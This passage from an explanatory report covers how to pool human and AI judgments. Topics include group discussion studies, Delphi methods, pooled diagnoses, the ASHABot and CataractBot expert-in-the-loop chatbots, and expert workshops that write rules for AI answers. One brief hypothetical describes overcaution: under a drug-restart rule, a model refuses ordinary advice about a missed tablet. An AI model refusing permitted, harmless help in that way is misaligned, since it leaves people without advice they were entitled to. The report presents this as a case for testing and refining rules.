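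Opinions converged within each group, but differences between groups grew, as would be expected from polarisation. Even so, the groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses. For 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. Discussion mattered, since second guesses on questions that nobody had discussed improved the crowd's average by less than 3 per cent.

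In a follow-up laboratory study with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. One person might know roughly how tall a storey is, and another how many storeys would fit in the tower. That would explain why a group could do better than the average of its members' guesses.

A hospital that convenes one panel should not expect the same benefit. Answers from one or two groups were no better than the average answer of the 5 or 10 people in them, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Four groups require 20 people, which would be too many for a single message from Ana but reasonable for a rule that will apply to thousands of answers.

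### Discussion after an AI debate

A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from discussion. The researchers recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. In most conditions, participants read a debate in which two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers. Some then discussed the debate in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator.

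Reading the debate raised accuracy in the discussion groups from 52 to 63 per cent, although this gain could be due to chance. After the discussion, accuracy was 62 per cent. When the researchers instead combined people's separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the vote, since individual judges in the same data were already right about 61 per cent of the time after reading the debate. Giving confident judges more weight raised the result to 65 per cent.

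In another condition, each person held the discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy went from 54 per cent after the debate to 57 per cent after the discussion, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The AI members did no obvious harm, but the experiment gives little reason to add them to a panel.

The two experiments may not conflict. Navajas and colleagues' groups could combine their members' partial knowledge, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants had all read the same arguments on a subject they knew little about. A panel of doctors reviewing one AI draft is closer to the second case.

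Panels of only AI models could do worse when they had to agree. In panels of three copies of the same model, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Models in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those in the majority. But discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in panels of seven that mixed different models. The researchers had instructed the models to hold particular beliefs, some of them false, so these figures are a better guide to conformity than to how accurate AI panels normally are.

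### Delphi and nominal groups

Two older methods let members hear one another's reasons while protecting their first judgements from the loudest or most senior person. In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s, the members never need to meet:

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
2. A coordinator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
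3. The experts revise their answers, again in private.
4. The coordinator repeats the cycle until the answers settle, then reports the average or the remaining disagreement.

In an early trial, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check which figure was correct, so the trial showed that the estimates converged but not that they became more accurate. Experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or merely because they dislike standing out, even anonymously.

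The *nominal group technique* takes place in a single meeting. Members first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns presenting one idea at a time until none are left, and the group discusses the ideas only to clarify them. Finally, everyone ranks the ideas privately and a facilitator adds up the rankings. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends both methods for collecting independent contributions and protecting each member's time to speak.

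The silent start helps with hidden profiles if members write down facts as well as opinions. In Ana's case, the pharmacist's note about the other medicine would come up before anyone had voted to restart the drug. The private ranking at the end lets a junior nurse disagree with a consultant without saying so aloud.

Neither method suits a person who needs an answer that night. A Delphi study can take weeks, because each round lasts until the slowest expert responds. It makes more sense for a group that writes rules in advance. For live review, a service can borrow the easiest step and have each reviewer record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

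### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and AI

Several doctors can produce a better diagnosis together than one doctor alone, even without speaking to each other. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,572 teaching cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise. Each participant had submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses without help, and the researchers merged lists from up to nine people.

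Their rule gave one point to a person's first diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. Suppose one doctor lists gallstones and then an ulcer, another lists an ulcer and then a heart attack, and a third lists a heart attack and then an ulcer. The ulcer gets 2 points, the heart attack 1.5 and gallstones 1, so the ulcer tops the combined list even though only one doctor put it first.

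Individuals were right in 62.5 per cent of cases, pairs in about 75 per cent and groups of nine in 85.6 per cent. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top three. Specialists working alone scored 66 per cent on cases in their own field, while pairs of doctors from other fields scored 78 per cent. When only one diagnosis was allowed, groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 percentage points.

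Pooling doctors' opinions works better for a diagnosis than for a yes-or-no question because a diagnosis can be wrong in many ways. If three of five doctors are wrong, they may each name a different disease, while the two who are right name the same one, so the correct answer can get the most votes without a majority.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to groups that included AI models. The study used 2,133 written cases from the same platform, 40,762 lists from doctors, and lists from five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It weighted the models and doctors according to their accuracy on a separate set of cases.

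The mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Doctors also improved the models' results, even though the five models combined outperformed 85 per cent of individual doctors.

Doctors could help because their mistakes differed from the AI's. Depending on the model, the AI left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases. An individual doctor had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, and a group of five doctors in 55 to 65 per cent. The models agreed with each other more than with the doctors, especially when the models were wrong. This fits Kohli's finding about correlated errors and suggests that a service that already uses several AI models would gain more from adding a doctor than from adding another model.

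Those models are now old, and since the best of them gained least from the doctors' help, today's stronger ones might gain less still. The cases were also selected for teaching, with the relevant facts already written down, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on the gains possible in a clinic. The doctors didn't have to persuade a frightened patient to mention a symptom or keep a patient waiting while several of them responded.

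Newer evidence still suggests that pooling judgments helps. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade press account of a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, reports that pooled input from clinicians helped AI models rank possible diagnoses in complex cases.

In all of Zöller and colleagues' cases, the doctors answered without seeing the AI's list, and a formula combined their answers with the AI's. Under prior approval, the doctor's judgment is not independent of the AI's unless the doctor commits to an answer before reading the AI's draft.

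Pooling of this kind requires a doctor to work through every case. Zöller and colleagues suggest an arrangement that takes less work, in which one doctor and a group of AI models diagnose separately, and a second doctor looks at the case only if they disagree or the first doctor is unsure. Wolf and colleagues propose something similar for mammograms, with extra readers only when the first two disagree. Both save labour on the easy cases, at the risk that the first two judges make the same mistake and nobody else looks at the case.

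### Questions without an answer key

All these results depend on having a correct answer to compare the judgments with. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls the existence of such an answer the main metaphysical assumption behind the theorems. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has breast cancer, but there is no such test for whether the couple whose fetus has a serious genetic condition would be wrong to end the pregnancy.

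Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the jury theorem does not need a strong version of moral realism. The answer only has to exist before the group votes. For instance, if a society's existing commitments determined the right answer, people could be more or less accurate about it, and a vote might help find it.

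But even if moral truth exists, nobody has a record of how often people's moral judgements are right. Wolf and colleagues knew where to set the quorum because radiologists have a record of hits and misses. We cannot tell whether the members of an ethics panel are right more or less than half the time, and the theorem has opposite implications in the two cases. We also cannot measure how far they share the same errors. Ten doctors from one hospital may agree about the couple's decision because they have all seen something that others miss, or because they trained in the same place.

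Experiments confirm that discussion changes moral judgements, but they don't show whether it improves them. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami (2022) asked groups of four or five to judge dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would benefit more people. The groups accepted breaking the rule more readily than their members did when judging privately, whether before or after the discussion. The researchers suggest that people find such decisions less stressful in a group. Less stress might help them think clearly, but it might also weaken a reluctance they ought to feel.

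Discussion can also bring opponents closer. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Joaquin Navajas and others had thousands of people discuss controversial actions in groups of three. Groups often agreed when the members with extreme views were unsure and somebody with a moderate view was confident. A confident moderate helps a group compromise, but a moral view isn't correct just because it is moderate and confidently held.

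Agreement on such questions can still be useful evidence of what people would accept. An AI mediator such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a divided group to endorse, should also be judged by what people would accept. The choice between a majority vote and a veto is then a question of fairness, because a bare majority could decide what a chatbot tells everyone else about abortion.

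Many sensitive questions mix facts with values, and a panel can treat them differently. For the couple, doctors could separately estimate the child's chances of surviving and of living without severe pain, and the service could pool their estimates. On whether to continue the pregnancy, the panel could list the considerations its members found important, including those that only one member raised, and leave out the vote.

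## Health-worker chatbots that send hard questions to experts

Microsoft Research India and its partners have built two WhatsApp chatbots that rely on human experts. ASHABot answers community health workers and passes the questions it can't answer to a panel of nurse-midwives. CataractBot gives eye-surgery patients an immediate answer, which one doctor checks afterwards. Both used GPT-4 and the same open-source software, but the experts responded far more reliably in one than the other.

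### From "I don't know" to a consensus

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), who visit homes to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and contraception after three or four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of training. In *ASHABot* (2024), Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues describe a chatbot they built for ASHAs with the Indian non-profit Khushi Baby.

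An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi. The chatbot searches a *knowledge base*, a collection of documents chosen by doctors, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the retrieved passages. If the passages don't contain the answer, the chatbot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several midwives.

This procedure tests whether the documents cover a question, not whether the answer is right. In a pilot, the software translated the Hindi word "ASHA" as "hope" and then told the user it didn't know. Field staff judged that 9 of the 299 answers it did give were inaccurate. Three of these errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. The fallback cannot catch inaccurate answers, because midwives receive only the questions the software didn't answer.

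GPT-4 combines the midwives' replies by fixed rules:

1. It ignores irrelevant replies. If fewer than three remain, there is no consensus.
2. If the remaining replies don't conflict, it merges them into one answer.
3. If they conflict, it counts the votes on each disputed point and keeps the version with the most. The answer leaves out the minority view.
4. If any point is tied, there is no consensus.

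If the midwives don't reach a consensus, the software asks more of them. In one example, five midwives are asked whether people with HIV receive a pension. Three say yes, one says no, and the fifth mentions only free treatment worth up to 500,000 rupees. The consensus answer includes both the pension, which the majority supported, and the treatment, which only one midwife mentioned but nobody contradicted. This rule preserves facts that only one member knows, which groups often neglect in discussion, but it also lets through a member's mistake if nobody contradicts it. On disputed points the majority decides, so two midwives who don't know that a drug is dangerous would outvote one who does.

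The ASHA receives the consensus answer, and doctors on the research team decide whether to add it to the knowledge base. If they add it, the next worker who asks the same question should get an immediate reply.

### Nineteen answers from the panel

Twenty ASHAs and 15 midwives in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan used the system for 107 days in 2024. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, although one sent 555 and two sent none. The software classified 1,612 messages as health questions and could not answer 264 of these, or 16 per cent.

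The midwives reached a consensus on only 19 of the 264 questions. These consensus answers took 59 hours on average to arrive, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* describes these answers as arriving "within hours".

The midwives received 6,915 prompts and agreed to answer 22 per cent of them. Sending every question once to all 15 midwives would have taken only 3,960 prompts, so many must have been repeats. The midwives were unpaid, and some found the questions too basic. Others ignored questions rather than admit they didn't know the answer, because they feared colleagues would judge them. The midwives also had no way to ask for missing details. One did not answer a question about how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk.

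Ramjee and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the small number of replies, which averaged 2.3 per question, although the rules required three. But if the replies had been spread randomly across questions, about 40 per cent of questions would have received at least three. Many replies were therefore probably irrelevant or contradictory, so recruiting more midwives would solve only part of the problem.

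Even three matching replies could be less reliable than they look. Two midwives who were neighbours discussed questions and answered on each other's phones, so their votes were not independent. Midwives may also share a mistaken belief. One ASHA thought iron tablets should be taken at night after food. ASHABot correctly recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, but her midwife agreed with her. If the documents had not covered this question and most of the panel had shared this belief, the consensus would have been wrong.

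The answers that bypassed the panel may have done more harm. If the pilot's 3 per cent error rate also applied in the field, about 40 of the 1,348 answers that ASHABot gave without help were inaccurate, twice the number of answers the panel supplied.

### Questions the workers kept from their supervisors

The ASHAs asked the chatbot things they were reluctant to ask a midwife or doctor. One asked about vaginal discharge, itching and burning, which she couldn't discuss openly with a male doctor. Others asked about child marriage, a quarrel between a husband and wife, and what to do when a pregnant woman has HIV. Some feared being scolded for not knowing the basics, and one midwife did complain to the researchers about "silly questions" from experienced workers.

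One ASHA had mixed up the vaccines for two babies at a crowded session. ASHABot's answer that she could give the missed vaccines the following month reassured her. Without it, she said, she would have gone back to the babies' homes repeatedly to check on them. The private chat made it easier for her to ask about her mistake, but it also meant that no supervisor learned of it, and the babies may have had fewer visits.

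Some ASHAs kept sensitive questions from the chatbot. One avoided asking about domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question to her. Another typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she believed the male field worker who had introduced her to ASHABot was writing the replies. The fear of being watched was partly justified, because the researchers and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the questions, although the researchers did not share the chats with supervisors.

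The fallback also sends the hardest questions to the people the ASHAs were trying to avoid. When an ASHA spoke her question, the midwives received the original recording, and her supervisor might recognise her voice.

### An immediate answer that a doctor checks

*CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore who are about to have cataract surgery, which replaces the eye's clouded lens. The people accompanying them, often their adult children, can also use it.

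The chatbot answers in about ten seconds and labels its answer with a question mark. The patient's surgeon receives both the question and the answer, which they can accept, reject or pass to a patient coordinator, who handles matters such as appointments and insurance. If the surgeon accepts the answer, the question mark becomes a green tick. If the surgeon rejects it, a red cross appears and the patient gets a message to wait for a correction. The surgeon types a rough correction, which GPT-4 turns into a polished answer with a green tick. After three hours without a response, a second doctor also receives the question.

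When the knowledge base has no answer, the doctor serves as a fallback. Otherwise, the doctor reviews an answer the patient has already read. Under Baum and Laux's test, this review comes too late if the patient acts on the answer before the doctor's tick or cross appears.

The tick can also slightly overstate what the surgeon has approved, because the surgeon doesn't see the polished version of a correction. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, checked 60 corrections and found GPT-4 had incorporated all of them properly. By the rule of three, a standard estimate for samples with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 per cent.

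Their 24-week deployment produced very different results from ASHABot's:

| | ASHABot | CataractBot |
|---|---|---|
| People asking | 20 health workers | 318 patients and companions |
| Experts | 15 nurse-midwives | 5 doctors and 2 coordinators |
| Messages | 1,761 | 1,992 |
| Sent to experts | 16% of health questions | Every medical or practical question |
| Outcome | Consensus on 7% of forwarded questions | Experts checked 92% of answers |
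| Average wait for the experts | 59 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |

*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), a study based on interviews with developers, explains the difference partly by what the people asking needed. Patients expected their surgeons to be busy and could often wait, but ASHAs usually needed an answer while they were helping someone, and some left that person without guidance when no answer came. The surgeons also had an easier task, since each dealt mainly with their own patients, could accept an answer with one tap and did not need two colleagues to reply as well.

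A wait of nearly three hours can still be too long, as one patient's companion pointed out: a late answer about eye drops is useless if the patient needs a drop every two hours. Doctors rejected 112 of the 1,150 medical answers in which the chatbot had offered advice during the 24-week deployment, according to *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025). Most corrections to medical answers added information, and only about 8 per cent corrected a fact. But while they waited, patients had no way of knowing whether the advice was incomplete or wrong.

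For riskier treatment such as cancer care, Ramjee and colleagues suggest sending patients only answers that an expert has verified. This would change the system to one of prior approval, and patients would have to wait for an expert to check the answers.

### Whether expert answers save later work

Both systems are meant to need less help over time because the experts' answers are added to the knowledge base. ASHABot's 19 consensus answers are too few to test this. The evidence is better for CataractBot, as experts accepted 66 per cent of its answers in the first four weeks and 85 per cent in the last four.

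By a rough calculation, this could save experts about a third of their time. One doctor estimated that dealing with a question took 15 to 20 seconds, and experts took an average of 1.6 minutes to supply a correction after rejecting an answer. If each check took 20 seconds and experts corrected every answer they didn't accept, 100 answers would have required about 88 minutes of work at the start and 58 minutes at the end. The saving cannot grow much beyond 60 per cent while experts check every answer, because the checks alone take 33 minutes.

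This leaves out the work of maintaining the knowledge base. Each evening, a senior surgeon received a spreadsheet of corrected answers and decided which to add. During the deployment, the surgeon approved 205 of 290 answers and edited about half of those.

The rise in acceptance may also overstate how much the answers improved. The deployment had no comparison group, and doctors may have become more willing to accept what they read. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons answered 144 questions taken from a patient chatbot, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. When they could edit drafts directly, the surgeons changed only 24 per cent of them. One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but he left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

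Accepting such drafts is not necessarily bad for patients. Other surgeons in the study rated the edited drafts as more accurate and complete than the answers written from scratch, which were about a quarter as long. They rated edited drafts as harmful seven times and answers written from scratch 14 times. But a green tick may mean only that the surgeon found the advice tolerable. If that advice becomes the standard answer, there is no record of the surgeon's own view.

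Some corrections created more work. In the 24-week deployment, one doctor approved advice to wait ten days before washing the hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the knowledge base, so the chatbot gave patients "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting the answer to suit their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a separate part of the knowledge base for each doctor, which would stop the contradictions but require several doctors to answer the same question.

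Answering personal questions does not save experts work later. If a patient asks when her operation is or which lens she will receive, the answer is useless to anyone else. Sachdeva and colleagues attributed experts' frequent failure to respond to these questions to the lack of future benefit. Experts left about 23 per cent of the answers to practical questions unchecked, compared with under 1 per cent for medical questions. Many of the practical questions came the day before surgery, when patients were waiting to hear what time to arrive. Giving the chatbot access to the hospital's schedule would help more than adding another expert, though it would expose more patient data to the software.

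### Reusing an answer for somebody else

A mistake in the knowledge base can reach many people. In CataractBot's pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the chatbot gave it to three people before someone corrected it. The software instructs GPT-4 to prioritize experts' additions over the original documents, so one bad addition can override correct information.

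An answer that is correct for one patient can also be wrong for another. A patient having cataract surgery under local anaesthetic may eat a light breakfast, but one having a general anaesthetic should arrive with an empty stomach. If both ask whether they can eat before surgery, reusing the first patient's stored answer for the second could be dangerous.

In a later talk, *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, Ho and Jain present a partial safeguard. When a new question resembles an old one, the chatbot shows the patient the earlier verified answer and asks whether it answers their question. This saves an expert's time and lets the patient reject a poor match, but a patient who doesn't know that the type of anaesthetic matters may well accept one. The chatbot could ask about the anaesthetic first if the expert had recorded which details the answer depends on.

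Answers can also go out of date. ASHABot couldn't answer questions about a new Rajasthan scheme that pays families who have a baby girl, until experts noticed the gap and added the information. That failure was fairly safe because the chatbot replied that it had no answer. If the payment later changed, the old document would still contain an answer, so the question would never reach a midwife. A review date on each stored answer would reduce this risk but require someone to check the answers.

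### More users and a staffed help desk

Both systems have grown. Ho and Jain report that more than 11,000 ASHAs have asked ASHABot over 50,000 questions, and that more than 3,000 patients at three hospitals have used CataractBot, with over 20 doctors checking its answers. The talk gives no new figures for waiting times or response rates. If ASHABot still couldn't answer 16 per cent of the 50,000 questions, about 8,000 would go to the midwives, who would have to supply at least 24,000 useful replies.

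*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* describes PROMPTS, an African text-message service for mothers. Its AI handles questions that are neither medical nor urgent and sends the rest to a dedicated help desk, rather than to volunteers with other jobs. To sort the messages, the developers trained a separate model on about 100,000 hand-labelled past messages. The model identifies each message's topic and scores the risk of an emergency.

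This takes more staff time than forwarding only the questions that the documents don't cover, because staff must also answer medical questions that the AI might have got right. But an answer in the documents isn't necessarily safe to send. Under this approach, Ana's question about restarting her antidepressant would go to a person even if the documents included a page on antidepressants in pregnancy.

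## Mental health and legal experts who write the rules for AI answers

PROMPTS sends medical questions to its help desk because its developers decided in advance that a person should answer them. A decision like that affects every later conversation, so it matters who makes it. AI companies and researchers have begun to involve groups of clinicians and lawyers, who write rules based on sample questions.

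Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, divide the work into four steps:

1. The group reads sample conversations from its field to see how a chatbot currently answers.
2. It agrees on standards for the rules, for instance that each rule must make clear when it applies.
3. It drafts the rules together.
4. Members give the rules to an AI model, read its new replies to the sample conversations, and go back to fix whatever went wrong.

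The last step is quick, because software can add the rules as instructions at the start of each conversation. Suppose a group working on messages like Ana's writes that the chatbot must never tell anyone to restart a drug. In testing, the model might also refuse to tell a patient who forgot one tablet to take the next one as usual. The group could then limit the rule to people who have been off a drug for several days.

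### Nineteen workshops at OpenAI

OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2024, without the testing. From January to April it held 19 video workshops of 60 to 90 minutes with nine American clinicians, eight of whom had doctorates in clinical psychology. Feng and other outside researchers helped run the workshops. In the early weeks the clinicians mostly sorted sample messages into categories. Later they proposed, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

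The sample messages prompted the most useful suggestions. One clinician thought the chatbot should ask how severe a person's dark thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another wanted it to ask how safe the person felt on a scale from zero to ten, and a third suggested asking what someone could afford before referring them to a therapist. The group also barred the model from playing down a user's feelings. Therapists sometimes help people by doing this, but one clinician doubted that a model could tell when it would help.

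The clinicians had no model that followed their rules, so they never learned whether the ban worked. Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024) call this problem a "participatory ceiling" in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, an earlier account of the workshops. People contribute to the rules but can't check or correct the effect. The clinicians also spent much of their time on wording, which the organisers thought an AI model could have polished afterwards.

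### Rules tested as the experts write them

Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad, a shared document editor, to solve these problems. Each expert can privately see how a model that follows the current draft of the rules answers a sample conversation, and can continue the conversation to look for weak points. If the model gives a bad reply, the group can rewrite it together, and a second AI model suggests a rule meant to produce replies like the rewritten one. Each time the group saves a version, the software generates new replies to all the sample conversations and checks the rules against the group's standards.

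The researchers tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules about the chatbot's tone and 25 minutes on firm limits to what it may do. Each group used PolicyPad for one task and a simpler editor for the other. The simpler editor had the same model for testing but lacked the built-in conversations, suggested rules and automatic check.

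The groups wrote 40 new rules with PolicyPad (51.9 per cent of the total), compared with ten (18.2 per cent) in the simpler editor. A rule counted as new if its idea did not appear in the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for their models, or in principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. An AI model screened the rules first, and two members of the research team made the final decisions. Their initial agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.41.

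New rules are not necessarily better. Experts who rated another group's work gave the rules from the two editors similar scores for importance and for how much they agreed with them. The groups also accepted every rule the AI suggested, so some of the new ideas may have come from the AI rather than the experts. One participant said that even imperfect suggestions gave them ideas, but accepting all of them could also be a sign of automation bias.

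Many of the new rules dealt with what the chatbot should find out early in a conversation. One group of lawyers wrote that it should "require the user to indicate their jurisdiction before providing full responses". This matters for a tenant with an eviction notice, because the number of days he has to respond depends on where he lives. Two mental health groups wanted the chatbot to assess risk more thoroughly before engaging deeply with a user. One of them wanted it to ask how long the problem had lasted, how distressing it was and what the person had already tried.

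Other new rules specified when to refer the user to a professional. A mental health group would let the model offer empathy and reassurance, but not treatments such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A group of lawyers would let the model answer users who ask what they can do, but would have it refer them to a lawyer if they ask what they should do.

### What lawyers would let a chatbot tell a client

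The lawyers' distinction between "can" and "should" has a longer history. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, twelve of them practising lawyers. They collected 33 realistic questions from a Reddit forum for legal advice and from known cases. Each expert saw 20 of the questions, along with seven kinds of response, from a bare content warning to a recommended course of action. The experts chose a few questions, worked alone to write down the best response and their reasons, and then discussed them. Writing alone first is close to the silent start of the nominal group technique.

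Cheong and colleagues sorted the experts' reasons into 25 considerations in four categories. The last column of this table applies them to the tenant:

| Category | Examples of considerations | What they could mean for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Location, legal knowledge, money, reliability of the account | Where does he live, and can he afford a lawyer? |
| The question | Facts, area of law, whether the user wants information or an opinion | Does he want the deadline, or a prediction of whether he will win? |
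| The AI | Accuracy, confidentiality, accountability | Is its information up to date, and could the landlord obtain the chat? |
| The impact | Effects on the user and on other people | Who else would lose their home? |

In one case, a user and his mother, who sit on the board of an advertising company, want to know whether the company can deduct their business trips. Law students learn to answer such questions in four steps: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. Under the experts' principles, an AI may complete the first two. It could explain that ordinary and necessary business expenses may be deductible, and that a holiday disguised as work could be fraud. It should not decide that these trips qualify and tell the user to claim them.

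Most of the experts accepted factual information of this kind, and many wanted the AI to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Few wanted it to recommend an action, though two chose that response for every case they worked on. Feng and colleagues later overstated the experts' opposition to recommendations by calling it unanimous.

Some of the experts' reasons concerned the weaknesses of AI in 2023, such as inventing court cases. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so rules based only on those weaknesses would need revising. But the experts would have had concerns about a perfectly accurate system too, according to *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, the University of Washington's summary of the workshops. For example, a chatbot has no professional duty to keep a client's secrets or to avoid advising both sides of a dispute.

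### How OpenAI used more than 170 clinicians

OpenAI's later work with clinicians was much larger and came closer to connecting written rules to the model's behaviour. In 2025, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and others analysed replies or gave general advice.

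OpenAI describes a five-step process in which it defines a type of harm, begins to measure it, has outside experts review its definitions and rules, trains the model, and measures again. The rules are detailed guides to good and bad replies in each type of conversation. For example, if a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT should take the user's distress seriously without confirming the belief.

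Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also had AI models grade replies to separate sets of difficult conversations, this time comparing the update with the previous version of GPT-5:

| Type of conversation | Replies that clinicians reviewed | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | AI-graded compliance, before and after the update |
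|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 677 | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 507 | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The news site heise, in *ChatGPT*, questioned the choice of GPT-4o for the clinicians' comparison. GPT-5 already differed from GPT-4o in many ways before this update, so the clinicians' ratings cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new rules. OpenAI also did not report how often each model gave undesired replies, so a 52 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 40 per cent to about 19, or from 4 per cent to about 2.

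### What one clinician's verdict is worth

The clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the clinicians approved of replies. If each called half the replies desirable, they would agree half the time by chance, and 74 per cent agreement would give a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If each called 80 per cent desirable, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa would be about 0.19.

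If each reply has a correct verdict and each clinician independently reaches it with probability *q*, two clinicians agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 71 to 77 per cent then implies that *q* is between 82 and 87 per cent. A single clinician would misjudge roughly one reply in seven, and a majority of three would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Both figures are too optimistic if the clinicians share some of their mistakes.

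Errors of this size matter less when clinicians compare two models over hundreds of replies. If anything, random errors make the difference look smaller. Suppose the true share of bad replies fell from 30 to 10 per cent, and clinicians misjudged 15 per cent of both good and bad replies. They would report a fall from 36 to 22 per cent, which is a reduction of 39 per cent instead of 67 per cent. Errors matter more when a company uses one clinician's verdict to decide whether a particular reply is fit to imitate, because a single error can make that decision wrong.

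The calculation also assumes that a correct verdict exists, which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists each rated 360 AI replies on eight qualities. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a standard measure where anything below 0.40 is poor. Replies about suicide, self-harm and psychosis produced some of the largest disagreements. The scores may be low partly because the replies were fairly similar, which left little real difference for raters to detect.

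Some of the disagreement was about principle. One psychiatrist gave high marks for respecting boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 out of 5. A colleague was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. When this colleague gave a 4, the first psychiatrist almost always gave a 2, so the average of 3 represented neither view.

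Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve such disagreements instead of averaging them. A rule-writing group can also reveal them, because its members have to decide whether the chatbot must give the reminder. Even if the members still disagree, the company and its users will know what the dispute is about.

### Who chooses the experts and the agenda

The groups so far have drawn on a narrow range of experts. Fourteen of the 22 experts who tried PolicyPad were still studying for a degree, though all had practical experience. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, mailing lists and similar channels, and all but two worked in the United States. Five of the ten mental health experts had also attended OpenAI's workshops. Feng and colleagues noticed that members rarely challenged each other, perhaps out of politeness, so agreement within a group may be weak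 evidence that other experts would agree.

Professionals also have an interest in rules that send people to professionals. Feng and colleagues count it as an advantage that therapists can use the rules to stop a chatbot from imitating and replacing them. But a tenant who asks whether to contest his eviction may have no access to a lawyer, and a rule that sends him to one could leave him without advice. Some of the experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops similarly said that an answer serves people poorly if it assumes money or services they don't have.

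Adding more groups from more countries would help with the first problem, and adding members of the public would help with the second, because the answers affect them.

Company control over the experts' work is harder to fix. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the clinicians in the 2024 workshops, and OpenAI or its collaborators set each agenda. The first published account of those workshops did not name the company or the subject. In the 2025 process, outside experts reviewed the company's definitions after it had chosen which harms to study. An OpenAI grant also supported Cheong and colleagues' workshops, although university researchers ran them.

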